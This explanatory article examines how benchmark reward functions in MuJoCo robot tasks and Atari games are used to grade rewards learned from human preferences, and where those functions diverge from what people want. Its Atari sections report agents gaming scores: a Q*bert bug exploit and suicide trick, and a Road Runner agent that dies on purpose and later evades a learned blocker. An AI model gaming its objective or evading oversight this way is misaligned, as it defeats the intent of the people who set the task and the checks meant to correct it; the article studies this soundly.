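# Flawed benchmark reward functions as the measure of learned rewards

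## How a learned reward is graded by benchmark return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the angles of the robot's joints, and chooses an action. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. After each action the environment also gives the agent a number called the reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode (one game or one run of the robot) is the return, and training adjusts the policy to make the return high.

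For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensors might roughly capture the goal, but an agent trained on it will often maximise the formula without doing what its designers wanted. Building on earlier, smaller experiments, Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward function, known as a learned reward, to people's judgements of the agent's behaviour and trained the agent on it.

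Researchers usually test a learned reward against a handwritten one. They work in standard test environments, each of which comes with its own reward function, the benchmark reward. They hide this function from the agent, fit a learned reward to feedback, train the agent on the learned reward, and then add up how much benchmark reward the trained agent collects. Most papers call the hidden function the "true" or "ground-truth" reward, but it can differ from what people want. Benchmark rewards for simulated robots can include a penalty for motor torque, which viewers can't see, or a bonus for every step without a fall, and they can leave out gait. In some games, an agent can keep collecting points without playing well. So a learned reward that is closer to what people want might produce an agent with a lower score than a learned reward that merely copies the benchmark.

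### From clips to a trained agent

Christiano and colleagues' procedure is a loop that begins with an untrained policy, which behaves more or less randomly. Software cuts that behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the clip in which better things happen, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The software records each pick or tie as a preference label and discards the pairs marked "can't tell". The contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, and the experiments with real feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

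The labels then train a second neural network, the reward model, which assigns a number to every step of behaviour. Let R(A) be the sum of those numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two sums into a prediction of what the person will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

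If the sums R(A) and R(B) are equal, the predicted probability of choosing A is one half. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, it is 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The fitting step compares these predictions with the actual labels by means of the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

loss = −[ y × log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) × log P(B preferred to A) ]

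where y is 1 if the person picked A, 0 if the person picked B, and ½ for a tie. In the example above the loss is 0.31 if the person did pick A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The training algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the total over all labels, and this pushes up the rewards of whatever people preferred. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people slip even when the better clip is obvious.

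The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of the environment's reward. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the software cuts new clips from it. The process then repeats, because a reward model fitted only to clumsy early behaviour predicts poorly on later behaviour.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between R(A) and R(B), so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction as long as the two clips have the same length. The labels therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale its output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This means that comparing its values directly with the benchmark's doesn't measure its error. Training an agent on the learned reward and measuring the agent's benchmark return avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the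 training algorithm as well as on the reward.

### Putting returns on a common scale

A return of 2,000 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the task. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour for training agents offline, therefore introduced a normalised score:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and a score of 100 to the average return of an expert. For the simulated walking robots, the expert is an agent trained with the standard algorithm soft actor-critic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns for the one-legged Hopper robot as −20.27 and 3,234.3. An agent with a return of 2,000 thus scores 100 × 2,020.27 / 3,254.57, or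 about 62. Scores above 100 are fairly common and mean that an agent collected more benchmark reward than the expert did.

Atari researchers use the same fraction, with a professional player's score as the upper reference point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints reference scores for Breakout of 1.7 points for the random policy and 30.5 for the professional, so an agent with 20 points has a human-normalised score of 0.64. The word "human" can mislead, because the professional only supplies a score for comparison and doesn't judge whether the agent played well.

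Other studies set the ends of the scale differently. *ANO* (2026) reports human-normalised scores for Atari and expert-normalised scores for simulated robots, but its expert is an agent trained with a different algorithm, TD3, so a full score represents a different return than it does in D4RL. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz and colleagues, combined preference labels with recorded human play and used a scale that runs from a random policy to the best result in the study. On that scale, the best method gets a full score even if every method in the comparison plays badly.

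The choice of normalisation scale affects how impressive a score looks, but not which of two agents scores higher on a given task, because each scale only shifts and stretches the same benchmark return. The normalised score therefore still reflects whatever the benchmark rewards or penalises.

### The scripted teacher

The benchmark reward used for grading can also supply the preference labels used in training. A scripted teacher is a program that adds up the benchmark reward over each of two clips and labels the one with the larger sum as preferred. Christiano and colleagues ran one, which they called a synthetic oracle, alongside their human raters to see how much worse the results were with human feedback.

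The scripted teacher became standard with *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning. They say that real human input would be ideal but is too slow for trying out many candidate algorithms. Researchers also have no access to a person's reward function, so with human labels there is no agreed quantity to check the agent against. A scripted teacher answers at once, and its labels come from a known function, so the agent's average return under that function can serve as its grade. B-Pref compares two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of teacher and ten runs of each, which comes to 480 training runs if the grid is full. At even one hour of labelling per run, one rater would need twelve working weeks.

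B-Pref grades a learned reward by dividing the return of the preference-trained agent by the return of an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward. A value of 1 means the two returns are equal. On the robot-arm tasks, B-Pref reports how often the agent succeeds, using the environment's definition of success.

Lee and colleagues knew that a perfectly consistent teacher is unrealistic, so they also programmed teachers that choose with Bradley-Terry randomness, flip one label in ten, weight the end of a clip more heavily than its beginning, skip pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour, or call near-equal clips a tie. All of these teachers still apply the benchmark reward, though imperfectly, and none is programmed with a different goal.

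Later work simulates more realistic labeling mistakes but still assumes that the benchmark reward represents the teacher's goal. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call access to an oracle "a limiting assumption" and replace it with teachers who get between 10% and 40% of labels wrong, for instance when two clips look alike or when they differ in the size of the motor torques. They define noise as the probability that a label differs from the one the benchmark reward implies. Under that definition, a viewer who marks down a fast but lurching run is making an error, even if the viewer wants a smooth run.

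### What a high score can establish

Christiano and colleagues treat benchmark return as the right test only when the benchmark reward generates the person's preferences, meaning that the person prefers clip A to clip B whenever the reward summed over A is larger than the reward summed over B. An agent that has learned from such preferences should collect a lot of benchmark reward, ideally about as much as an agent trained directly on it.

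A perfect scripted teacher always meets the condition because it only compares sums of benchmark reward. Whether people meet it has to be tested, and Christiano and colleagues had reasons to doubt it in their own experiments. They removed the torque penalties from the robot tasks because raters can't see torque, so formulas that included those penalties were poor stand-ins for human preferences.

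The written instructions for comparing Hopper clips can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Raters were told to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and, if the two were "roughly tied", whichever was higher up. Suppose the robot moves 0, 1 and 2 units to the right in three clips, at heights of 3, 2 and 1, and a difference of 1 unit counts as a rough tie. The 0-unit clip then beats the 1-unit clip on height, the 1-unit clip beats the 2-unit clip on height, and the 2-unit clip beats the 0-unit clip on distance. A reward function can't generate this cycle because adding up the rewards in each clip always puts the clips in a ranking.

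The case is constructed and the condition is strict, so benchmark return could still be a decent guide if people's preferences differed from the benchmark reward only rarely, or only about behaviour that trained agents never show. The same guidance also brought the raters' labels closer to the benchmark reward. For the two-legged Cheetah robot, the criterion was simply to move right as fast as possible. Labels from people using their own judgement would probably differ more from the benchmark reward than these did.

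A benchmark score can therefore bear on two questions: whether a method can reconstruct a known reward function from comparisons alone (recovery), and whether the trained agent does what the people giving feedback want (intent). With scripted labels, the score measures only recovery, because no people gave feedback. With human labels, it mixes the two. The same low score can result from too few labels, a reward model that fitted them badly, or a training algorithm that failed to exploit a good reward model. It can also occur when all of this went well but the raters wanted something the benchmark doesn't reward.

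*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily the distinction between scripted and human labels is overlooked. It reports that agents trained on people's preferences do worse than agents trained on the "oracle reward", and proposes a method for closing the gap. The gap is clearly a shortfall if a script produced the labels, but if people produced them, part of it could reflect their disagreement with the oracle reward, and closing that part would make the agent worse by the raters' own standards.

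Recovery is still worth testing, because there is little reason to trust a method with an unknown function and inconsistent labels if it can't reconstruct a known function from consistent ones. But perfectly consistent labels are evidently not always easier to learn from. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that on one of the D4RL Hopper datasets, scripted labels remained ineffective for the existing methods they compared, even in large quantities, so they used human labels there instead.

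Christiano and colleagues also evaluated agents on tasks with no reward function to compute, by stating the goal in words and having a person judge how well the agent fulfilled it. They describe this as "the situation where our approach would be practically useful". The numerical test can be run only on tasks that already have a reward function, and those tasks don't need a learned one.

Nine years later, the numerical test is the main one in the 2026 papers considered here. Luu and colleagues use a method that extends the labels on ten pairs of clips to thousands of unlabelled pairs. They take most of the original labels from scripted teachers, citing "common practice". They grade the walking robots by D4RL's normalised score, and they cite as evidence for their reward model that its outputs correlate strongly with the benchmark reward on a door-opening task. They also find that some agents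 trained on preferences beat agents trained on the benchmark reward, with a success rate of 84% against 79% on the same task. A learned reward can do better on such a measure only by getting the agent closer to the benchmark's own goal.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) also generates its labels from a hidden task reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, as is standard practice for controlled evaluation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) replaces the usual tasks with pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Instead of the usual score, it compares how the learned reward and a ground-truth reward rank the same stretches of behaviour, but it still treats the ground-truth reward as the standard of correctness. The usual benchmark data also remains available through *Minari* (2026), a public library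 of reinforcement learning datasets that distributes 31 from the D4RL collection.

Luu and colleagues ran one experiment on a real robot arm instead of in a simulator. A person compared video clips of the arm, giving five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The researchers graded the result by counting how often the arm succeeded. It lifted the banana in eight out of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven.

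## What the locomotion rewards pay for

The walking robots in D4RL, like the ones Christiano and colleagues used, come from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments that the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. The MuJoCo physics simulator computes how the robot's body responds to its motors, and a few lines of code turn the result into a reward. That code is public, so anyone can check what a score on these tasks measures.

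Five of the robots matter here. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner that moves only within a vertical plane. Hopper, with one leg, and Walker2d, with two, also move in a plane. Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid, a rough model of a person, move in three dimensions. The reward for one step has the same general form for all of them:

reward = survival bonus + a × forward speed − b × (sum of squared motor commands) − contact cost

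The survival bonus is a fixed reward for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. Forward speed is in metres per second and is negative when the robot moves backwards. The third term, the control cost, depends on the commands that set each motor's torque, which range from −1 to 1 (−0.4 to 0.4 for Humanoid). The formula squares the commands before adding them, so one motor at full strength adds as much to the control cost as four at half strength. The contact cost, which only Ant and Humanoid have, grows with the square of the external forces on the body, such as the force of a foot hitting the ground.

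The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages give these default settings for version 5 of the robots:

| Robot | Motors | Survival bonus | Speed weight (a) | Control weight (b) | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | none | 1 | 0.1 | nothing |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted by 0.2 radians or more |
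| Walker2d | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | torso outside 0.8 to 2.0 m, or tilted by 1 radian or more |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | torso outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 17 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | torso outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

An episode otherwise lasts 1,000 steps. The reward includes speed at every step, so a HalfCheetah that averages 5 m/s over a whole episode gets 5,000 points for speed. For every robot except Humanoid, one point per step equals the reward for moving at 1 m/s.

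### How much the control cost can matter

HalfCheetah has six motors. If all six run at their limit, the squared commands add up to 6 and the control cost is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 per step, or 600 points over an episode. The same calculation for the other robots gives very different results:

| Robot | Highest control cost per step | Over 1,000 steps | Speed that pays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.6 | 600 | 0.6 m/s |
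| Hopper | 0.003 | 3 | 0.003 m/s |
| Walker2d | 0.006 | 6 | 0.006 m/s |
| Ant | 4 | 4,000 | 4 m/s |
| Humanoid | 0.272 | 272 | 0.22 m/s |

D4RL's normalised scale expresses a difference in return as a percentage of the gap between the expert and random policies. For Hopper that gap is 3,254.57 points, so the highest possible control cost is worth less than a tenth of a normalised point. If the gap for HalfCheetah were 12,000 points (an expert running at about 12 m/s), a control cost of 600 points would be worth 5 normalised points. The control costs of two trained agents would normally differ by less than that, since both must use their motors to run, but even two or three normalised points can decide which of two similar methods scores higher.

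Raters who follow Christiano and colleagues' instruction to prefer the faster Cheetah will therefore sometimes contradict the benchmark reward. This can happen only when the two speeds are within 0.6 m/s of each other and the slower robot uses less torque, so the control cost is a small distortion on this robot.

On Ant, the control cost can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent runs at 5 m/s with every motor at full strength, and another runs at 2.5 m/s with every motor at half strength. The faster one scores 1 + 5 − 4 = 2 points per step, less than the slower one's 1 + 2.5 − 1 = 2.5. The speeds are invented, but the weights are the defaults. If the expert and the random policy were 4,000 points apart, the control cost alone could span the whole normalised scale.

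The control penalty also lowers the bottom of that scale, which is the score of a random policy. A HalfCheetah whose commands are picked uniformly between −1 and 1 has an average squared command of one third per motor, and so loses about 200 points per episode. A HalfCheetah that lies still and sends no commands loses none. If the random policy makes no forward progress, the motionless robot scores about 200 points more, which gives it a normalised score slightly above zero.

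### What a torque penalty stands in for

Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on torque, which raters can't see, but people may still want low torque. Somebody who buys a robot presumably cares how long its battery lasts, and a clip of a second or two doesn't show that.

The Farama Foundation itself interprets the HalfCheetah penalty this way. Its *Release Notes* for MO-Gymnasium, an extension of the library for agents with several objectives, describe a trade-off between saving battery and speed. The squared form also has some physical basis. In an electric motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, and the heat lost in the windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque wastes about four times as much energy. Lower torque plausibly also reduces wear on a real robot's gears and joints.

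Smoothness is a weaker justification, because the control cost measures the size of the commands, not how they change. A motor that flips between 0.3 and −0.3 at every step incurs less than a tenth of the penalty of one that holds a steady command of 1, even though its motion is likely to be much rougher. A reward meant to produce smooth movement would have to penalise changes. The language model in *PROF* (2025), a system that generates reward code for imitating recorded behaviour, did this for Walker2d by subtracting penalties for abrupt changes in velocity and for unsmooth actions.

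Even if everyone agreed that energy matters, they would still have to agree on how much weight to give it. HalfCheetah's weight of 0.1 means that running one motor at full strength is worth it only if it adds at least 0.1 m/s, while on Ant the same effort has to add 0.5 m/s. MO-Gymnasium reports speed and control cost as separate numbers and leaves the weights to the user. According to the Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page, weights of 1.0 for speed and 0.1 for control cost give the ordinary benchmark reward.

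The developers also treat the weight as adjustable. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of the current version, recommends starting at 0 when loading a new robot and raising the weight as needed. Its examples use the Ant task with models of two real four-legged robots, at a weight of 0.001 for the ANYmal B and 0.05 for the smaller Go1, compared with 0.5 for the standard Ant. The comparison is rough, because the same command can mean a different torque on a different robot, but the standard weight clearly isn't based on measured energy use. The announcement also describes the standard models, which date from around 2012, as unrealistic compared with actual robots, so using less torque in the simulator is weak evidence that a real robot would use less battery power.

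The meaning of a low score therefore depends on what people want from the robot. Suppose an agent trained on preference labels runs fast with its motors at full strength and loses points for the motor effort. If the people who gave the labels care about energy, the lost points reflect a real defect, which their labels could not have prevented because the clips didn't show motor effort. If they only want speed, the agent has done what they asked and the lost points are an artefact of the formula.

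### Staying up

Hopper's reward function gives as much for each step without a fall as for 1 m/s of speed. A Hopper that balances on the spot for a full episode scores about 1,000 points, which is a normalised score of 31 under D4RL's reference returns, even though the task is to hop forward. A Hopper that moves at 3 m/s and falls after 250 steps also scores about 1,000. For Humanoid, the bonus for not falling is worth as much as running at 4 m/s. Standing still for a full episode therefore scores 5,000 points, and walking at 1 m/s throughout scores only 6,250.

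Under all of these formulas, a robot that can run without falling earns more reward than one that stands still. But early in training, a robot that tries to move will often fall and lose the bonus for every remaining timestep, while one that stands still keeps receiving it. An agent can therefore settle into standing still before it learns to take a stride. Whether it does depends on how widely the training algorithm explores.

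GPT-5 wrote a reward with a similar incentive for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which studies how to combine preference learning with prior knowledge about a task. The researchers gave GPT-5 the code of a two-legged walker, without its reward function, and asked for a reward that would make the robot walk. GPT-5 returned a sum of three terms, with up to 1 point for moving at the right speed, up to 0.5 for an upright torso and up to 0.5 for the right torso height. A walker that stands still, upright and at the right height, gets half of the maximum. The speed term is also nearly flat at low speeds, so early in training only the two posture terms give the agent useful guidance.

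Even with a survival bonus, an agent can sometimes improve its return by ending the episode early. For example, an Ant that picks its commands at random has an average control cost of 1.33 per step, which is more than its survival bonus of 1. If it makes no progress, it loses an average of a third of a point per step.

Ending episodes early also causes a problem for experiments with learned rewards because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it reveals part of the task to an agent that never sees the benchmark reward. If the episode stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters without any labels about falling.

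When a fall ends the episode early, what the agent learns depends on the zero point of the learned reward, which preference labels don't determine. Suppose a learned reward gives a struggling Hopper −0.5 per step. A Hopper that falls after 10 steps loses 5 points and one that struggles on for 1,000 steps loses 500, so the agent does better by falling. Adding 1 to the reward at every step gives the Hopper 0.5 per step instead, so the agent does better by staying up. Two learned rewards that fit the labels equally well can therefore produce opposite behaviour. For the same reason, a constant positive reward can teach a robot not to fall.

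Christiano and colleagues therefore let the episode continue after a fall. They replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights and angles, which the agent had to learn about in the same way as the rest of the reward. This is a fairer test of what the agent can learn from the labels. Their "true" reward differs from the standard Gym reward because it has no torque costs and includes a penalty for falling, so their returns can't be compared directly with returns on the unmodified robots.

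### Speed without a gait

None of the five formulas has a term for legs, arms or symmetry. The limbs affect the reward only through the forward motion they produce, the torque they use, the forces on them and whether they keep the torso within its limits. Within those limits, posture does not affect the reward. A Walker2d can lean forward by 50 degrees for an entire episode without losing any reward, because its limit is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

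HalfCheetah has no posture limit, and its episodes never end early. If it flips over and moves forward on its back, it collects the same reward as it would on its feet at the same speed and torque. Ant has a limit on its torso's height but not on its orientation, so an Ant on its back still collects the survival bonus as long as the centre of its torso is at least 0.2 metres above the ground.

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge Ant first on whether the robot stood upright, and on speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. A rater who followed these instructions would prefer a slow upright Ant to a fast one on its back, while the benchmark reward would be higher for the fast one unless its torque and contact penalties were much larger. The instructions for Hopper and Walker used height as the tiebreaker, although the benchmark gives no reward for extra height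 once the torso is within its limits. Neither the instructions nor the benchmark rewards covered gait for any of the robots.

DeepMind's Control Suite, another collection of MuJoCo tasks, has a Walker with a reward of a different kind. *Residual Reward Models* gives the formula for the walking task. Let h be the height of the torso in metres, u its uprightness (1 when it is vertical, 0 when it lies flat and −1 when it is upside down) and v the forward speed. Then

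stand = (3 × H(h) + (1 + u) / 2) / 4

move = v, but never less than 0 or more than 1

reward = stand × (5 × move + 1) / 6

Here H(h) is 1 at a height of 1.2 metres or more and drops along a bell curve below that, reaching 0.1 at 0.6 metres. A Walker that stands upright at full height has a stand value of 1. Each step, it gets one sixth of a point if it doesn't move and a full point if it moves forward at 1 m/s.

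Multiplying posture by speed makes standing still much less rewarding than adding them, as Gymnasium does. At 1 m/s, ignoring the tiny control cost, Gymnasium's Walker2d earns 2 points per step, one of them for staying up, so it would lose half its reward by stopping. The Control Suite's Walker would lose five sixths.

*Residual Reward Models* also argues that under this product a fallen walker "earns nothing however fast it slides". Under the formula, this is true only if the walker is upside down. If the torso lies flat near the ground, H is close to zero but the uprightness term is one half, which gives a stand value of about 0.125. A walker sliding at 1 m/s in this position earns 0.125 points per step, not far below the 0.167 for standing still.

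The reward reaches its maximum of 1 once the torso is vertical and at least 1.2 metres up and the speed is at least 1 m/s. A relaxed walk, a sprint at 3 m/s and a hop on one leg all score 1,000 points over an episode if the torso stays in position. The formula has no control cost, so it also doesn't distinguish an efficient stride from a wasteful one. When a scripted teacher compares two clips in which the reward stays at 1, it computes equal sums, so its labels give an agent no information about gait.

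The missing terms are hardly a fault for the Control Suite's original purpose, which is to compare training algorithms. Its designers count running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions for its Humanoid, and an algorithm that reaches the target speed in an ugly way has still solved the problem it was given. The missing terms become a problem only when researchers use the same reward to judge whether an agent moves as people want.

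### The same robot in different versions

The Gym robots appeared in 2016 as version 0 and are now at version 5. Some revisions corrected errors in the reward or in the robot's body, so returns for the same robot aren't always comparable across versions.

The contact cost has changed most often. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users noted that the contact forces for Ant and Humanoid were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0. The reward therefore depended on which MuJoCo release a researcher had installed. Version 4 of Ant left out the contact cost unless the user enabled it, and an error in version 4 of Humanoid kept it at zero. Version 5 includes the cost for both robots.

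The effect on Ant's score is small. The contact cost can't exceed 39 points per episode, because the simulator outputs 78 force values, version 5 clips each to between −1 and 1, and the weight is 0.0005. The effect on learning could be larger, because the agent also observes the forces. Ant's default observation has 105 numbers in version 5, up from 27 in version 4.

Before version 5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also received the survival bonus on steps when they were outside their limits. Leaving the limits normally ends the episode, so the error added at most one extra bonus, which is 5 points for Humanoid and 1 point for the others. But the Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster with the correction.

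Versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d mistakenly gave the left foot a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. The mismatch favored using the two legs differently, so a limp in an agent trained on the older versions may come partly from the feet. Release 0.21 of Gym also changed Humanoid's body, without a new version number. The Farama Foundation warns that v2 and v3 training results from before that release are not comparable with those from after it.

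These differences matter when researchers copy another method's score from an earlier paper or normalise a new return using old reference returns. They matter little within a paper that runs every method on the same robot and simulator. D4RL's reference returns date from 2020, before versions 4 and 5 existed, so a normalised score for a version 5 Walker2d compares a robot with equal feet to an expert whose robot had unequal feet.

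Version 5 also reports each reward term separately at every step, which shows whether an agent lost points through low speed, falls or high torque. Hopper and Walker2d didn't provide this breakdown before. Ant did, but the figure it labelled control cost was sometimes the contact cost.

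## What the Atari score pays for and how agents exploit it

Researchers wrote the reward formulas for the walking robots, but the Atari rewards came from game designers, who decided around 1980 how many points to give people playing at home. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs Atari 2600 games for agents, reads the score from the emulated console's memory after every step and gives the agent the change as its reward. If the score goes from 150 to 175, the reward is 25. In most games the rewards add up to the final score. In Pong, where both sides can score, the agent gets 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses.

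### What training changes

Researchers often alter this reward for training. The standard settings listed by Christiano and colleagues clip every reward to between −1 and 1 and treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode.

Clipping turns any reward above 1 into 1 and any reward below −1 into −1. In Space Invaders, each invader in the nearest row is worth 5 points and the mothership that sometimes crosses the top of the screen is worth 200, as much as 40 of those invaders. After clipping, every hit is worth 1, so the mothership is worth the same as a single invader. Clipping lets researchers use the same training settings for games with very different point values, but they usually report the unclipped score, so agents are often trained on a different reward from the one used to grade them.

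In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games without clipping rewards. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the mothership every time it appeared. They attribute this to the lack of clipping, and add that agents trained this way chase large rewards "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective".

Clipping would do more damage in Skiing. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), the agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step as a time penalty, then receives a large reward at the end that depends on how many gates it skied through. With clipping, the agent loses 1 point per step and the final reward can't exceed 1, so the gates matter about as much as a step or two of skiing time.

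Preference labels also omit the size of the difference in reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* points out that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to involve rewards in between.

Ending the episode when the agent loses a life adds a penalty for dying that the game designers didn't include. The game continues with the next life, but the training algorithm ignores everything that happens afterwards. If an agent would collect another 500 points with its remaining lives, the algorithm treats a death as a loss of all 500, although the game score may not fall.

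Christiano and colleagues withheld life losses and game endings from their preference-trained agents because these signals would have revealed part of the task. They let a fallen Hopper continue for the same reason. When a script supplied the labels, they replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong.

### What the score leaves out

The flaws in a game score fall into three groups. A bug is a programming error that awards points the designers didn't intend. A legal trick follows the rules as programmed but earns points in a way the designers didn't expect. An omission is something players care about that the score doesn't count.

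In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer searches an underground temple for treasure. Dying takes away a life but no points, so an explorer who dies twice on the way to a key has the same score on reaching it as one who gets there unharmed. The deaths lower the final score only if the explorer later runs out of lives with treasure still in reach. A person watching would probably call the unharmed explorer the better player, and the human raters in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments did penalize deaths.

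In Seaquest, the researchers' own changes caused most of a similar-looking flaw. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to resurface. The researchers had removed the boundaries between games, so an agent that suffocated carried on in a new game with only a small penalty, which they had also added. The extra shooting time was worth more than the penalty.

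As an invented example, suppose shooting earns 10 points per second, a trip to the surface takes 10 seconds, and each game lasts for four tanks of air if the submarine never surfaces. Suppose also that the penalty at the end of the game is 50 points. Skipping the four trips gains 400 points, or 350 after the penalty. In the ordinary game, however, scoring ends when the player runs out of lives, so a player who never surfaces loses the points a longer game would have brought.

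The game's own score showed that something was wrong. Ibarz and colleagues' preference-trained agents averaged 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent that used the same human demonstrations but trained on the game's reward. The comparison is uneven, because the preference-trained agents received feedback on less than 1% of their experience. Ibarz and colleagues also blame the labels, which didn't reflect how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. But the penalty and the missing game boundaries came from their setup, not from the Atari score.

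Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw nearly the same behaviour in agents trained on the ordinary score with ordinary game endings. Their submarines dived to the bottom, fired left and right and soon ran out of oxygen. After the full training time, the six runs on this game averaged between 947 and 2,850 points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that training gets stuck in a local optimum, because the behaviour scores far better than random play and small changes to it don't improve the score. A badly chosen penalty or a weak training algorithm can therefore lead to a submarine running out of oxygen, and a video of the behaviour doesn't show which one caused it.

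### A bug and a trick in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, and must not fall off or touch an enemy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, this algorithm makes 798 random variants of a neural network, tests each for one episode, and averages the 50 best as the starting point for the next round.

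Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched one agent play and discovered that it had found a bug. After finishing the first level, the agent jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points before the researchers' time limit. The researchers don't know what causes the bug.

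The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably, and it got a low score in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. The run still averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. That is about three times the average of the expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues, which was 89,210. The agent's median score would have been low.

A second Q*bert agent used a legal trick. After collecting some points, it stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for this behaviour.

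The trick depends on episodes continuing after a death, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately allowed so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If losing a life had ended the episode, the agent would have gained nothing from the new life. Raters who followed Christiano and colleagues' instructions would also have discouraged the trick, because those instructions describe jumping off the side as "very bad".

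### Dying to replay a level

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a Road Runner agent that also scores more by dying. The player is a bird that runs from a coyote, earning points by eating birdseed and more by knocking the coyote out. The agent learns to get itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, and the game then makes it repeat part of that level. It earns more there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues credit earlier research with finding the exploit and don't report a score for it.

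Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which "a human gamer would never be stuck". It differs from the Q*bert bug because the score presumably still ranks the best play first, since an agent that had mastered Level 2 would outscore one that keeps replaying Level 1. But the agent that replays Level 1 scores higher than one that moves on to Level 2 and is still bad at it. Many comparisons between training methods involve agents of about that middling skill.

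The exploit was also hard to remove. Saunders and colleagues were testing whether a person could protect an agent from its worst mistakes, and for this game they counted any death on Level 1 as such a mistake. A person blocked the fatal moves for the first few hours, then a neural network trained on that person's decisions took over. After 16 million frames the agent began to die often again. Videos showed that it had found a new version of the exploit. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner, where the network apparently didn't detect the danger, and waited for the coyote.

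### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs from the bottom floor to the top to free her joey from monkeys. She gets points for reaching the joey, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. They call the reward "ill-defined" because, they say, punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing to the joey.

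They found the problem by reading the agent's policy instead of watching for odd behaviour. Their agents describe the screen as objects and the distances between them, and choose actions with a decision tree, so a person can follow the reasons for each move. To correct the behaviour, they added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided agent completed the level in every test.

The table gives the average scores that Delfosse and colleagues report, with the human-normalised score calculated from them. PPO is a standard training algorithm, and here it trains an ordinary neural network whose only input is the screen.

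| Player | Score | Human-normalised score | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 52 | 0 | not reported |
| PPO, newer game settings | 790 | 25 | no |
| Decision-tree agent, no guidance | 2,777 | 91 | no |
| Human reference | 3,035 | 100 | not reported |
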